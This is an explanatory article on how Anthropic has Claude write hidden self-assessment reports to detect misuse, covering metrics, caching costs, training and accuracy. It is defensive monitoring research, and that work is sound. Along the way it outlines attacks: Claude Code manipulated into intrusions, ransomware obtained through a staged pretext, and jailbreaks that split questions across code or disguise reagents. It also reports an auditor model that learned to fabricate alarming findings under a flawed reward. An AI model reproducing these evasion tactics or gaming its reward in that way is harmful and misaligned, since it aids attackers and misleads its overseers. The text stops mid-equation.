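# Claude's self-assessment: how Anthropic uses the model to detect misuse of itself

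## What misuse detection is and what Anthropic already had

Self-assessment is a method that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, uses to find people who misuse Claude. Right after each response, Claude writes a short report, which the user never sees, on whether the conversation was harmful. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) described the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, published on Anthropic's Safeguards Blog on 16 October 2026. Anthropic publicised it on X at the end of that month. O’Shei (2026) replied on 30 October in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raising the concern that Claude is reviewing itself.

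Zhang and colleagues present self-assessment as an additional layer of safeguards. Most of the other layers are older than Fable 5, and each has gaps.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means a person using a model to cause harm, which is a different problem from a model causing harm on its own initiative. Anthropic judges misuse against its Usage Policy, the published rules on what people may not do with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the policy covers areas such as child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity, with more detailed guidance for fields like healthcare and finance. Self-assessment is slightly broader in scope. It looks for potentially harmful requests, of which possible violations of the Usage Policy are the main example.

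Zhang and colleagues cite a case that became public in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic described the targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker*. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did most of the work on its own, so much of the evidence must have been in its long runs of technical activity, and relatively little in what people typed.

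By the following autumn, this way of working had spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (harvesting a model's outputs to train a competing one). The cases include a network of fake dating apps and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

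In one of the cyber cases, a Russian-speaking espionage actor targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if any did, rewrote it and tested it again until none did. A defence that relies on a fixed list of known bad patterns soon becomes outdated against such an actor.

The other case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys left in by the developers. The attackers also stole AI API keys, the credentials that let a company's software call a model, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the malicious traffic would have run under a victim's name. One attacker claimed to have collected bug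 bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, from two of the companies it was extorting. Viewed individually, many of the attackers' requests to Claude were ones an honest security researcher would also make.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. The cases show the range of misuse but not how common it is.

### Fable and Mythos

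The attackers in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the less capable tiers of the Claude family. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, and held back a general release until it had stronger safeguards. In June it launched a successor model under two names: Claude Fable 5, which is for everyone and has the safeguards on, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for approved organisations and has some of them lifted. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview in most cases, or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the current pair on 9 November, again as one model with two sets of safeguards.

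Fable's near absence from the threat report is only weak evidence that its safeguards work. Fable was available for less than three of the roughly nine months the report covers, and nobody can count the misuse that escaped detection.

### How to measure a detector

A classifier sorts conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. Engineers can build one by training a model on labelled examples, or they can build a prompted classifier by giving a general language model the written policies and a conversation and asking it to classify the conversation. A probe is much smaller. It reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text, rather than the text itself. The model computes those numbers anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

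Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful.

Suppose that a service handles 100,100 conversations in a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector flags 80 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, which both sound respectable. Its precision is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%. A person who works through the flags will find twelve or thirteen harmless conversations for every harmful one. In general, with *p* for the share of all conversations that are harmful:

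precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would raise the example detector's precision only to 100 out of 1,100, or 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 80 out of 180, or 44%. This is why researchers usually fix the false-positive rate at a low value and compare detectors by their recall. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report that self-assessment on Fable 5 reaches 78% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. They used a stronger prompted classifier to decide which conversations counted as harmful.

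How much a false positive matters depends on what the flag does. If it only queues a conversation for review, a mistake wastes some of a reviewer's time. If it stops the response, a mistake denies an answer to a user who did nothing wrong.

### The layers already in place

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview from an AI governance research organisation, sorts developers' defences by where they act. Some shape the model itself through the choice of training data and later training, while others monitor use and limit access once the model is in use. Testing before release informs both. Anthropic has safeguards at each of these stages, and misuse detection is part of monitoring.

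The innermost layer is Claude's own training. Anthropic trains the model to decline requests for help with harmful illegal activity and to recognise attempts to write malicious code or fraudulent content. An advantage of refusals is that Claude can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse. But people can get around them by hiding what the work is for or by using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its trained limits. A refusal also blocks only one request, so the person can rephrase it and try again.

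Real-time classifiers are separate Claude models, prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of harm during a conversation. When one detects, say, an attempt to generate spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

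The best-documented of these systems is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, says that cost and refusals limited the first version's use in practice.

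The first version also missed some attacks because it judged inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a codebase and have Claude reassemble it, or get Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answer, so that the input and output each looked harmless on its own. The new system evaluates them together, which more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing but increased computation by 50%. To offset the increase, Anthropic added a probe that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more computation. The full system adds about 1% to computing costs, and in a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

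Despite those good numbers, Anthropic needed more, partly because its classifiers don't cover every kind of misuse. Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. When one of them fires, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said it had tuned them cautiously, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions. Four of the seven areas in the September threat report fall outside those three subjects: influence operations, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons. Blocking requests as broadly in those areas would be hard to defend, because so much ordinary marketing, finance and engineering work resembles them, so other layers have to handle them.

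Offline monitoring, meaning review after Claude has delivered its response, is one of them. No user is waiting for the result, so an offline classifier can be slower and larger than a real-time one, and therefore more accurate, as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out. The report, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, also includes a result that suggests late detection can be useful. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight chemical-weapons questions past an early set of classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, and those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Someone who spends 50 hours looking for a jailbreak leaves a long record of attempts, and a reviewer who finds it the next day may still be in time. The argument is weaker where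 a little help is enough to do damage, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is lower in those cases.

Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Ten thousand political posts from one account are probably an influence operation, even if each post is unremarkable. To detect such patterns, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level misuse. The company applies it to computer use, where Claude operates a machine directly, and to possible cyberattacks. As with any summary, details that seem unimportant in the first step are lost before the second.

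Human investigators come last. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that follows leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The team works out what an actor was doing and, where it can, who the actor is, then bans the accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) records that this team investigated the espionage campaign. Investigators can connect a conversation to a criminal forum or a leaked credential, which a classifier reading only that conversation could not do. But there are few investigators, and they need somewhere to start. Anthropic later studied cyber misuse in 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through both automated safeguards and investigations. It concluded that dangerous actors now differ from the rest in how they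 orchestrate the AI's work rather than in technical skill. That orchestration is hard to see in any single message.

### The missing piece

Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that volume, a detector must use very little compute to check everything. Probes meet that requirement, but a probe only gives a score for the kind of harm its builders trained it to find, and cannot explain what happened in a three-hour coding session. A prompted classifier built on a strong model can follow such a session, but it has to read the whole session first. The sessions that most need careful analysis, those in which Claude works for hours through tools and files, are also the longest and so take the most compute to reread.

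Zhang and colleagues argue that better coding, reasoning and autonomy make each new model more useful to malicious actors, so monitoring has to improve at the same rate. A small classifier whose ability stays fixed will fall behind as the models improve.

A model that monitors its own conversations has already processed them in full, and it is as capable as the model under review because they are the same model. Anthropic researchers had already come close to this idea in an earlier post on the company's Alignment Science Blog. The post tested two kinds of monitor that reuse the main model's internal representations to save compute, and measured how well they spotted instructions for biological weapons. One of the systems used for comparison had no separate classifier. The researchers instead added a classification prompt to the main model and let it answer.

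## How Claude writes the report after each response

Self-assessment works much like that comparison system. Zhang and colleagues credit several earlier projects in which a language model monitors its own behaviour. They extend the idea to misuse, in a product people use every day.

Immediately after Claude responds to a user's message, Anthropic's system appends a short instruction to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude answers with a report, and the system then removes both the instruction and the report. The user never sees them. They also stay out of Claude's context, the text it works from when it writes its next response, according to AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng.com.

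Because the report is removed from the text Claude sees, Claude can't tell a user who asks later what it reported, and a high score doesn't make it more careful in its next response. In a conversation with 20 responses, Claude writes 20 reports, each covering everything up to that point, without seeing any of the earlier ones. This prevents a mistaken verdict from biasing later reports, but it also means that Claude has to notice the evidence for a well-founded suspicion again each time.

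The instruction can also include context about the session. AI寒武纪 describes a tag that lets an administrator declare a session to be legitimate research into vulnerabilities in a particular open-source system. Claude then does not flag work on that system, but still flags attacks on anything else.

### The five fields

Claude's report has five parts:

- a verdict on whether anyone in the conversation asked for something potentially harmful
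- the kind of harm
- a priority score, which tells Anthropic how urgently a person should review the conversation
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on the reasons for the assessment

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 adds in *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝* (2026) that Claude writes all this as a single line of JSON, a standard text format with labelled fields. A program can therefore sort thousands of reports by score or kind of harm without interpreting prose. The reports probably record the kind of harm as a category and a subcategory, because AI寒武纪 lists the two separately among the things Anthropic grades when it trains Claude to write the reports.

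The highest priority score is 10, and 新智元 treats scores of 7 and above as high priority. The article also describes two examples that Anthropic published. In one, a user says their company is running a security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder, which Claude writes. The user then asks for changes that turn the script into ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment, and Claude makes the changes. The hidden instruction follows as the fifth turn. In its report, Claude classifies the conversation as ransomware, records that it did not refuse, and assigns a priority of 10.

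The user's first request might well have come from an honest security tester, but the second revealed the user's purpose. Because Claude assesses the whole conversation, it can interpret the first request in light of the second. The example also shows Claude recognising harm in a request it had just fulfilled. Anthropic chose the example, so it shows only that Claude can do this, and how often it does would have to be measured.

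In the other example Claude refuses a harmful request but still files a report, recording the refusal and setting the priority at 5. Without such reports Anthropic would lose track of people who try, fail and rephrase, which is how many jailbreaks begin. The refusal field lets reviewers separate refused requests from answered ones, which need a different response. Both are evidence about the user, but an answered request is also evidence of a gap in Claude's training, and someone may already have the harmful material. That would be a good reason to give this report a 5 and the other a 10, although the two requests may also have differed in seriousness.

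新智元 presents this as betrayal, with Claude smiling at the user and then writing a denunciation behind their back. Its tone is sensational, but its description of the mechanism agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues.

### Why Claude doesn't have to reread the conversation

As Lockwood explains in *What are KV caches really?* (2026), a language model answers a question in two steps. It first processes the whole input, called prefill, which a chatbot's user experiences as the pause before the first word appears. It then writes its answer, called decode.

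During prefill the model processes all the input tokens in parallel, but during decode it has to run once for every token it writes, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. This is why Anthropic charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, according to 新智元's *全球程序员都在给Anthropic白送钱！官方终于看不下去了* (2026), an August article about an Anthropic post on saving tokens.

As it processes a token, the model computes two lists of numbers for it in each of its layers, a key and a value. When a later token comes along, the model computes a third list for that token, a query, and compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the model takes in. For a token at position *t*, the standard formula is:

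information taken in = sum over *i* ≤ *t* of *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, with *w*ᵢ proportional to exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *q*ₜ is the query, *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the key and value of token *i*, *d* is the length of a key, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. The sum includes only the current token and earlier ones, so adding later tokens doesn't change a token's key and value. The system can therefore compute them once and store them in the KV cache (K for key, V for value).

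When Claude finishes a response, the cache covers the whole conversation. In a programming session, that includes what the user typed, the files Claude read, and the output of the commands it ran. To get a report, the system only has to process the instruction's few new tokens and let Claude continue from there.

The cache's limits explain much of the design of self-assessment. The cache is only valid for an unbroken run of text from the beginning, so Anthropic has to put the instruction at the end. Putting it at the beginning would change every key and value after it. The cache also expires, and the August article advises Claude Code users to compress a long conversation before they take a break, because Claude will have to reread it at full price afterwards. Writing the report straight after the response avoids that cost, which a review the next morning would probably incur.

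A cache only works for the model that produced it, and the same article warns that switching models mid-session invalidates everything stored so far. A stronger model might write a better report on a conversation than the Claude model that took part in it, but it would first have to read the conversation. The saving therefore depends on having Claude review itself, which is the feature O’Shei objects to. O’Shei does accept that reusing the active context avoids the delay and computation of sending a transcript to a separate moderation model.

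### What a report costs

Zhang and colleagues write that self-assessment requires a short instruction and "a few output tokens". According to both Chinese articles, a report takes about ten output tokens on average, and self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude. AI寒武纪 says the percentage was measured on production traffic. Both articles draw on the same Anthropic announcement, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

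Ten tokens seems too few for five fields. A one-sentence explanation alone would normally take 15 or 20, and a complete line of JSON perhaps 60. Claude probably writes the full report only when it flags a conversation, and otherwise writes something much shorter, such as a single field marking the conversation as harmless, though this is an inference. For example, if Claude flags one conversation in 50 and uses 60 tokens for each flagged report, the average is ten when the other 49 reports take about nine tokens each, which is enough for one labelled field. If full reports are about 60 tokens long, at most a sixth of all reports can be full ones, because a larger share would push the average over ten even if the rest were empty.

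If this is right, Claude gives no reason when it judges a conversation harmless, so an investigator who later found that Claude had missed something could not tell from the report why.

The figure of 2% is plausible. If Claude reads 500 new tokens and writes 500 in a turn, and each written token counts as five read ones, as in Anthropic's prices, the turn comes to 3,000 units. A ten-token instruction (the published example is eight words long) and a ten-token report add 10 + 50 = 60 units, or 2%. The share is smaller in longer turns, such as when Claude writes a lot of code.

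### A worked example

If a conversation has 20 turns of 1,000 tokens each, a separate model that rereads it from the beginning after every turn reads 1,000 tokens after the first turn, 2,000 after the second, and so on up to 20,000, for a total of 210,000. If self-assessment needs 50 tokens a turn, for example 40 for the instruction and 10 for the report, it adds 1,000 tokens over the same conversation.

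With *n* turns of *L* tokens, the separate model reads *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, while self-assessment at *s* tokens a turn adds *n* × *s*. The first total grows with the square of the number of turns, while the second grows in proportion to it. At 100 turns the totals are 5,050,000 and 5,000, so the ratio has risen from 210 to 1,010. *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me* (Diogo, 2026) describes the same quadratic growth in AI agents, which reread their whole context every time they use a tool.

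But this comparison overstates the advantage of self-assessment, because a separate model could keep its own cache. It would then read each turn in full only once, 20,000 tokens altogether, and take the rest from the cache. The memory for this second cache would cost money, but most of the gap would disappear.

Writing a token costs more than reading one, which counts against a method that has the main model write. The August article puts the cost of working on a cached conversation at a tenth of the normal price. That ratio may be out of date, since 钛媒体's *Claude把“回忆”砍到2毛5，OpenAI的万亿参数正在失去护城河* reported in early September that Anthropic had cut its price for cached reading. Diogo argues that cached reading costs the provider close to nothing, whatever customers pay for it.

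The table applies both assumptions to the 20-turn conversation. Costs are in units of one ordinary input token, and a written token counts as five. Each reviewer writes ten tokens a turn.

| Reviewer | Tokens read in full | Tokens taken from a cache | Tokens written | Cost with cached tokens at a tenth | Cost with cached tokens free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model without a cache | 210,000 | 0 | 200 | 211,000 | 211,000 |
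| Separate model with its own cache | 20,000 | 190,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 21,000 |
| Self-assessment | 800 | 210,000 | 200 | 22,800 | 1,800 |

Self-assessment is much cheaper than a separate model that rereads everything, on either assumption. A separate model with its own cache costs a little under twice as much as self-assessment at the August prices, and nearly twelve times as much if cached reading is free. The last column is probably closer to Anthropic's actual costs, since Anthropic is the provider.

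The table also rests on the assumption that the two models cost the same to run, though a separate classifier can be far smaller than Claude. If it cost a twentieth as much per token and had its own cache, it would be cheaper than self-assessment in both columns, but Anthropic would lose the larger model's understanding of the conversation. The economic case for self-assessment is therefore strongest where a small classifier isn't good enough and the alternative is a second model about as capable as Claude.

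### Compared with Constitutional Classifiers

AI寒武纪 writes that some separate safety models take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing power. The article doesn't name a system, but the figure probably refers to the first version of Constitutional Classifiers, which required 23.7% more computing power.

Nearly all of that compute went to reading. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, based its estimate on the average number of tokens in users' inputs and Claude's outputs, taken from a random sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges. The input classifier read every input token and wrote one token. The output classifier read every output token and wrote none, because an extra component produced a score directly. In self-assessment, by contrast, Claude has almost nothing new to read and writes a few tokens.

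The successor system of January 2026, which adds about 1% to the computation required, keeps that figure low partly in the same way as self-assessment, because its probe reuses work the main model has already done. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared a probe combined with a small classifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, to that classifier alone, in a test on exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. The combination could resist attacks better than the small classifier did, with a hundredth of the computation. One reason for combining them is that a probe and a separate classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do.

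Self-assessment requires far less computation than the separate classifiers of 2025, but no less than the best system Anthropic had built by early 2026. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since Anthropic measured them on different models and different traffic. Constitutional Classifiers can also stop a dangerous answer while Claude is still writing it, which self-assessment can't do because the report comes after the response. With a few extra tokens, self-assessment covers every kind of misuse in the Usage Policy and gives a reviewer a reason as well as a score.

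A prompted classifier could do that too, but its prompt must include the written policies each time, along with the conversation. The self-assessment instruction is too short to contain them, so Claude must have learned in training what Anthropic counts as harmful and how to report it in five fields.

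## How Claude is trained to assess itself

A capable language model can recognise a good deal of harm without special training. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and Hull (2023) put a model's response into a fixed prompt and asked another instance of a model whether the text was harmful. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two leading models of the time, this cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. The models also judged better when the question came after the text rather than before it, which is where self-assessment has to put the question anyway.

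That may be enough for text that anyone would call harmful. But Claude also has to know where Anthropic draws the line in less obvious cases, which of the company's categories a case belongs to, and how urgent it is. 凤凰网's *Fable 5.5测试曝光，Claude每次回答后，还会执行一条你看不到的指令* (2026) says the hidden instruction is about a dozen tokens long, so this knowledge has to be in Claude's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The reports are also too short for Claude to reason in writing before giving its verdict. According to the same article, the report on a harmless conversation is a single field, "flagged": false.

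According to AI寒武纪, Anthropic trains Claude in two stages to assess itself. In supervised fine-tuning, Claude learns to reproduce example reports. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reports and Anthropic scores them.

### The teacher

A teacher model, Claude Mythos Preview, uses the full written policies to write a strict example report on each conversation.

AI寒武纪 describes Mythos Preview, the teacher, as the stronger model. That must be true relative to the smaller Claude models that learn from it, but it is doubtful relative to Fable 5, which Anthropic says is about as capable. The teacher's advantage over Fable 5 is therefore probably that it is given the policies, and perhaps time to reason about them.

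Researchers call this kind of training context distillation. One model produces answers with the help of a long prompt, and another learns to produce the same answers without it. In symbols, training adjusts Claude's weights so that

*p*(report | conversation, short instruction) ≈ *p*ₜₑₐ(report | policies, conversation)

where *p* is the probability that Claude gives to a report and *p*ₜₑₐ is the probability that the teacher gives to it. The policies appear only on the teacher's side. Claude never reads them during this training and has to work out what they require from the teacher's verdicts. If no example turns on a particular rule, Claude has no way to learn that rule, and if the teacher misjudges a subject, Claude will probably misjudge it too.

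The choice of conversations therefore matters as much as the quality of the reports. If every training conversation about encrypting files involved ransomware, Claude could match the teacher perfectly by flagging any mention of encryption, but it would then also flag administrators who encrypt backups. To prevent this, the training set needs harmless conversations that closely resemble the violations. It also needs variety in language and format. If all the violations were short chats in English, Claude might miss one in a three-hour coding session in Russian.

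### Learning from bad conversations without imitating them

A language model learns by predicting tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in a training example and adds up the results. This sum is the loss, and the program adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

Suppose an example report contains three tokens that Claude might get wrong. Claude gives a probability of 0.5 to the harm flag, 0.9 to the category and 0.01 to the priority score of 10. The three contribute 0.69, 0.11 and 4.61 to the loss, for a total of 5.41. Most of the loss comes from the priority score because Claude gave it such a low probability.

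A full training example consists of the user's messages, Claude's responses, the hidden instruction and the report. AI寒武纪 writes that Anthropic masks everything except the report, meaning that only the report's tokens count towards the loss:

loss = − sum over *t* in *R* of log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *R* is the set of positions that the report occupies. The conversation's tokens appear only to the right of the bar, as text that Claude has read, so Claude is not trained to write them.

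In the ransomware example that Anthropic published, Claude did what the user asked, so the conversation contains working malware. If the loss included the tokens of that response, training would mainly make Claude more likely to write malware on request, since a response of 2,000 tokens and a report of 60 would mean that 97% of the terms in the sum came from the response. The mask excludes the response from the loss, so Claude learns that such a conversation calls for a report with a priority of 10 without being trained to write the script.

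Anthropic could avoid the problem by training only on conversations in which Claude refused, but then every violation in the training set would come with a refusal, and Claude might learn to treat its own refusal as the sign of harm. It would miss the violations it had helped with, which are the ones Anthropic most needs to find.

The mask doesn't completely separate the two skills. Claude uses the same weights to answer the user and write the report, so training on reports could also change its answers, for example by making it warier of ordinary requests. AI寒武纪's claim that the mask keeps Claude from learning bad behaviour is right about direct imitation, but only a comparison of Claude's answers before and after the training could rule out side effects.

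### An earlier system without the mask

*Self-Guard* (2023), by Wang and colleagues, is the oldest of the projects that Zhang and colleagues credit, and it took the opposite approach. It trained small open models to end every answer with a tag, either "harmful" or "harmless". A simple filter removed the tag and, if the tag was "harmful", replaced the answer with a stock message before the user saw it.

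Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout. They first taught the models to tell harmful text from harmless text, using data from research on toxic language, with a written reason before each conclusion. They then taught the models to attach the tag, using ordinary questions and answers as well as harmful ones that GPT-3.5 had generated. The loss covered the answer as well as the tag, so the models also learned to write the harmful answers. The researchers wanted the models to answer every question in detail and relied on the tag for safety.

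The method worked well against the attacks of the time. In a test that combined 200 harmful questions with nine jailbreaks, it cut the average success rate of attacks on an early version of the open model Vicuna from 61.1% to 5.2%. A system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless only lowered the rate to 44%. The training changed scores on tests of general ability by less than 1%. Both training steps helped. Without the lessons on harmful text, the success rate was 9.75%, and without the lessons on tagging, the models never wrote a tag.

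The wording of the tags made little difference. With "cat" for harmful and "dog" for harmless, 4.7% of attacks succeeded. The researchers suggested that developers use secret tags, because an attacker who knows the tags can search for inputs that make the harmless one more likely.

In *Self-Guard*, the model has no trained refusals, so if it tags a harmful answer as harmless, the user receives that answer. Claude does refuse, and if it reports wrongly, Anthropic misses a lead but the user receives the same response. Anthropic has no reason to weaken Claude's refusals for the sake of the reports, and the masked loss lets it train Claude to report without weakening them.

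The two systems also judge different things. Most of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined were harmless answers to harmful questions. For example, when a user asked how to promote intolerant views, the model gave advice about empathy and active listening and tagged its answer as harmless. That tag is correct for a filter, but Claude's report should still flag the request.

### Six scores

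*Self-Guard* did not use reinforcement learning. Anthropic probably added it because imitation weights every token of a report equally. In a 60-token report, the harm flag may take one token and the explanation 20, so Claude could reduce its loss substantially by copying the teacher's phrasing while still getting some verdicts wrong.

Reinforcement learning scores the finished report instead. Usually, a model writes several reports on the same conversation, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. AI寒武纪 lists six things that count towards the score.

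Claude's assessment has to be in a valid format, with the correct harm flag, category and subcategory. The category and subcategory are scored separately, so Claude can get credit for recognising fraud even if it names the wrong type. Claude also has to state correctly whether it refused, which can be hard when it gave the user part of what they wanted. Because urgency is a matter of degree, its priority score is graded by how close it is to the teacher's.

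This example and its weights are invented. A user says he is running a training exercise for staff and asks for a text message that looks like it came from a bank. He then pastes in 200 phone numbers and asks for messages that get the recipients to reply with their card PINs, and Claude writes them. Each part of Claude's report on the exchange can earn one point, but the point for the priority score drops by a tenth for every step between Claude's score and the teacher's.

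| Part | Teacher's answer | Claude's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | valid | valid | 1 |
| Harm flag | harmful | harmful | 1 |
| Category | fraud | fraud | 1 |
| Subcategory | phishing | identity theft | 0 |
| Refused | no | no | 1 |
| Priority | 8 | 5 | 0.7 |

The report earns 4.7 points out of 6. Claude would have earned one point, for the format, if it had called the conversation harmless, and 5.8 if it had named the right subcategory but set the priority at 10.

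The one-sentence explanation is not among the six parts. Claude learns to write it by imitation, and the score does not depend on whether it is true or gives the real grounds for the verdict. Claude must also decide on the verdict before writing the explanation, because a harmless verdict comes with no explanation. A reviewer should use the explanation as a hint about where to look in the conversation, then check the conversation itself.

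### Teaching Claude when not to flag

A badly designed reward can teach a model to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They tried rewarding it for how concerning its findings were, and they tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted something to find. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

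Haiku did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. Even then, Rosu and Wang had to mix in models with nothing to find to keep false positives low. In their best version, half of the training served this purpose. Haiku then scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

The six scores give Claude less opportunity to cheat in this way. Claude loses as many points for a priority that is too high as for one that is too low, and it can't search for new evidence. But the mix of harmful and harmless conversations still matters. Suppose, in the invented scheme, that Claude gets all six points for correctly calling a conversation harmless, and one point for either flagging a harmless conversation or missing a violation. Claude then loses about the same number of points for either mistake, so it does best if it flags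 a conversation whenever harm is more likely than not.

The likelihood that a conversation is harmful depends on where it comes from. Suppose one kind of request is three times as common in harmful conversations as in harmless ones. If half of the training conversations are harmful, three-quarters of those with this request are harmful, and Claude learns to flag it. In real use, where perhaps one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, only about 0.3% of those with the request would be harmful, so nearly all of the flags would be mistakes. Anthropic can correct for this by training on many more harmless conversations or by penalizing false alarms more heavily than misses.

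### When the policies are in the weights

After both stages, Claude applies policies that are not in its prompt. Leaving them out saves more computation than it would for a separate classifier, which can keep the policies at the start of its prompt and reuse their cached keys and values for every conversation. In self-assessment, the policies would have to come after the conversation, where cached keys and values can't be reused, so Claude would have to process them again after every response. Policies 10,000 tokens long, for example, would more than quadruple the cost of a turn in which Claude reads and writes 500 tokens.

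Anthropic could instead put the policies at the start of every conversation, where Claude would process them only once. But Claude would then see them while answering the user, which could affect its answers, and users could try to get Claude to reveal them.

Policies stored in the weights are hard to change. When Anthropic revises a policy, it can give the new text to a prompted classifier the same day, but Claude keeps applying the old one. To update Claude, Anthropic would need new reports from the teacher, including reports on old conversations for which the right answer has changed. It would then have to train Claude on them, score its reports against the new answers, and check that it handled the other kinds of harm as before. Because the same weights also answer users, this would produce a new version of Claude. Anthropic would also have to repeat the work for each model because, according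 to 凤凰网, self-assessment runs on every Claude model released since Fable 5.

Some changes would need much less retraining than others. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policies restricted in 2023. Some, such as requests for malware, were plainly harmful, while others, such as requests for financial or health advice, were often harmless. After training, 6% of malware attacks on the early Vicuna succeeded, compared with 87% of attacks asking for financial or health advice. When the researchers added training examples for each kind of request, the average success rate across all 13 fell from 38% to 9%.

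A model can apparently work out from what it already knows that malware is harmful, but it has to be taught rules that are merely a company's choice. Anthropic's tests, which left cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, also suggest that a model can recognize plainly harmful requests without being trained on that type of harm. Claude might therefore need little or no retraining if Anthropic revised its policy to cover a new type of scam, but a change in how much detail about a pathogen is acceptable would require new examples of both acceptable and unacceptable requests.

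Until the retraining is done, Anthropic has some partial remedies. It can add a rule for a particular session to the hidden instruction, as it does for authorised security research. It can also use a separate prompted classifier, which reads the full policies, to check flagged conversations that seem worth investigating. 凤凰网 describes this check as part of the normal process. When a policy becomes more lenient, the classifier can dismiss flags that only the old policy justified. But when a policy becomes stricter, Claude won't flag newly prohibited conversations, so the classifier won't read them unless another detector picks them up.

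## How accurate the reports are and how accuracy grows with model size

Anthropic measured the accuracy of self-assessment on a sample of real traffic from Claude Fable 5, according to 新智元. Zhang and colleagues report that at a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger prompted classifier labeled harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones (those scoring 7 or more). The classifier presumably assigned those scores, because Claude doesn't score conversations it classifies as harmless and so would not have scored the 6% it missed.

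The high figure for serious cases implies a lower one for the rest. If *h* is the share of harmful conversations that are high-priority, and *x* is Claude's recall on the others, then

0.78 = 0.94*h* + *x*(1 − *h*)

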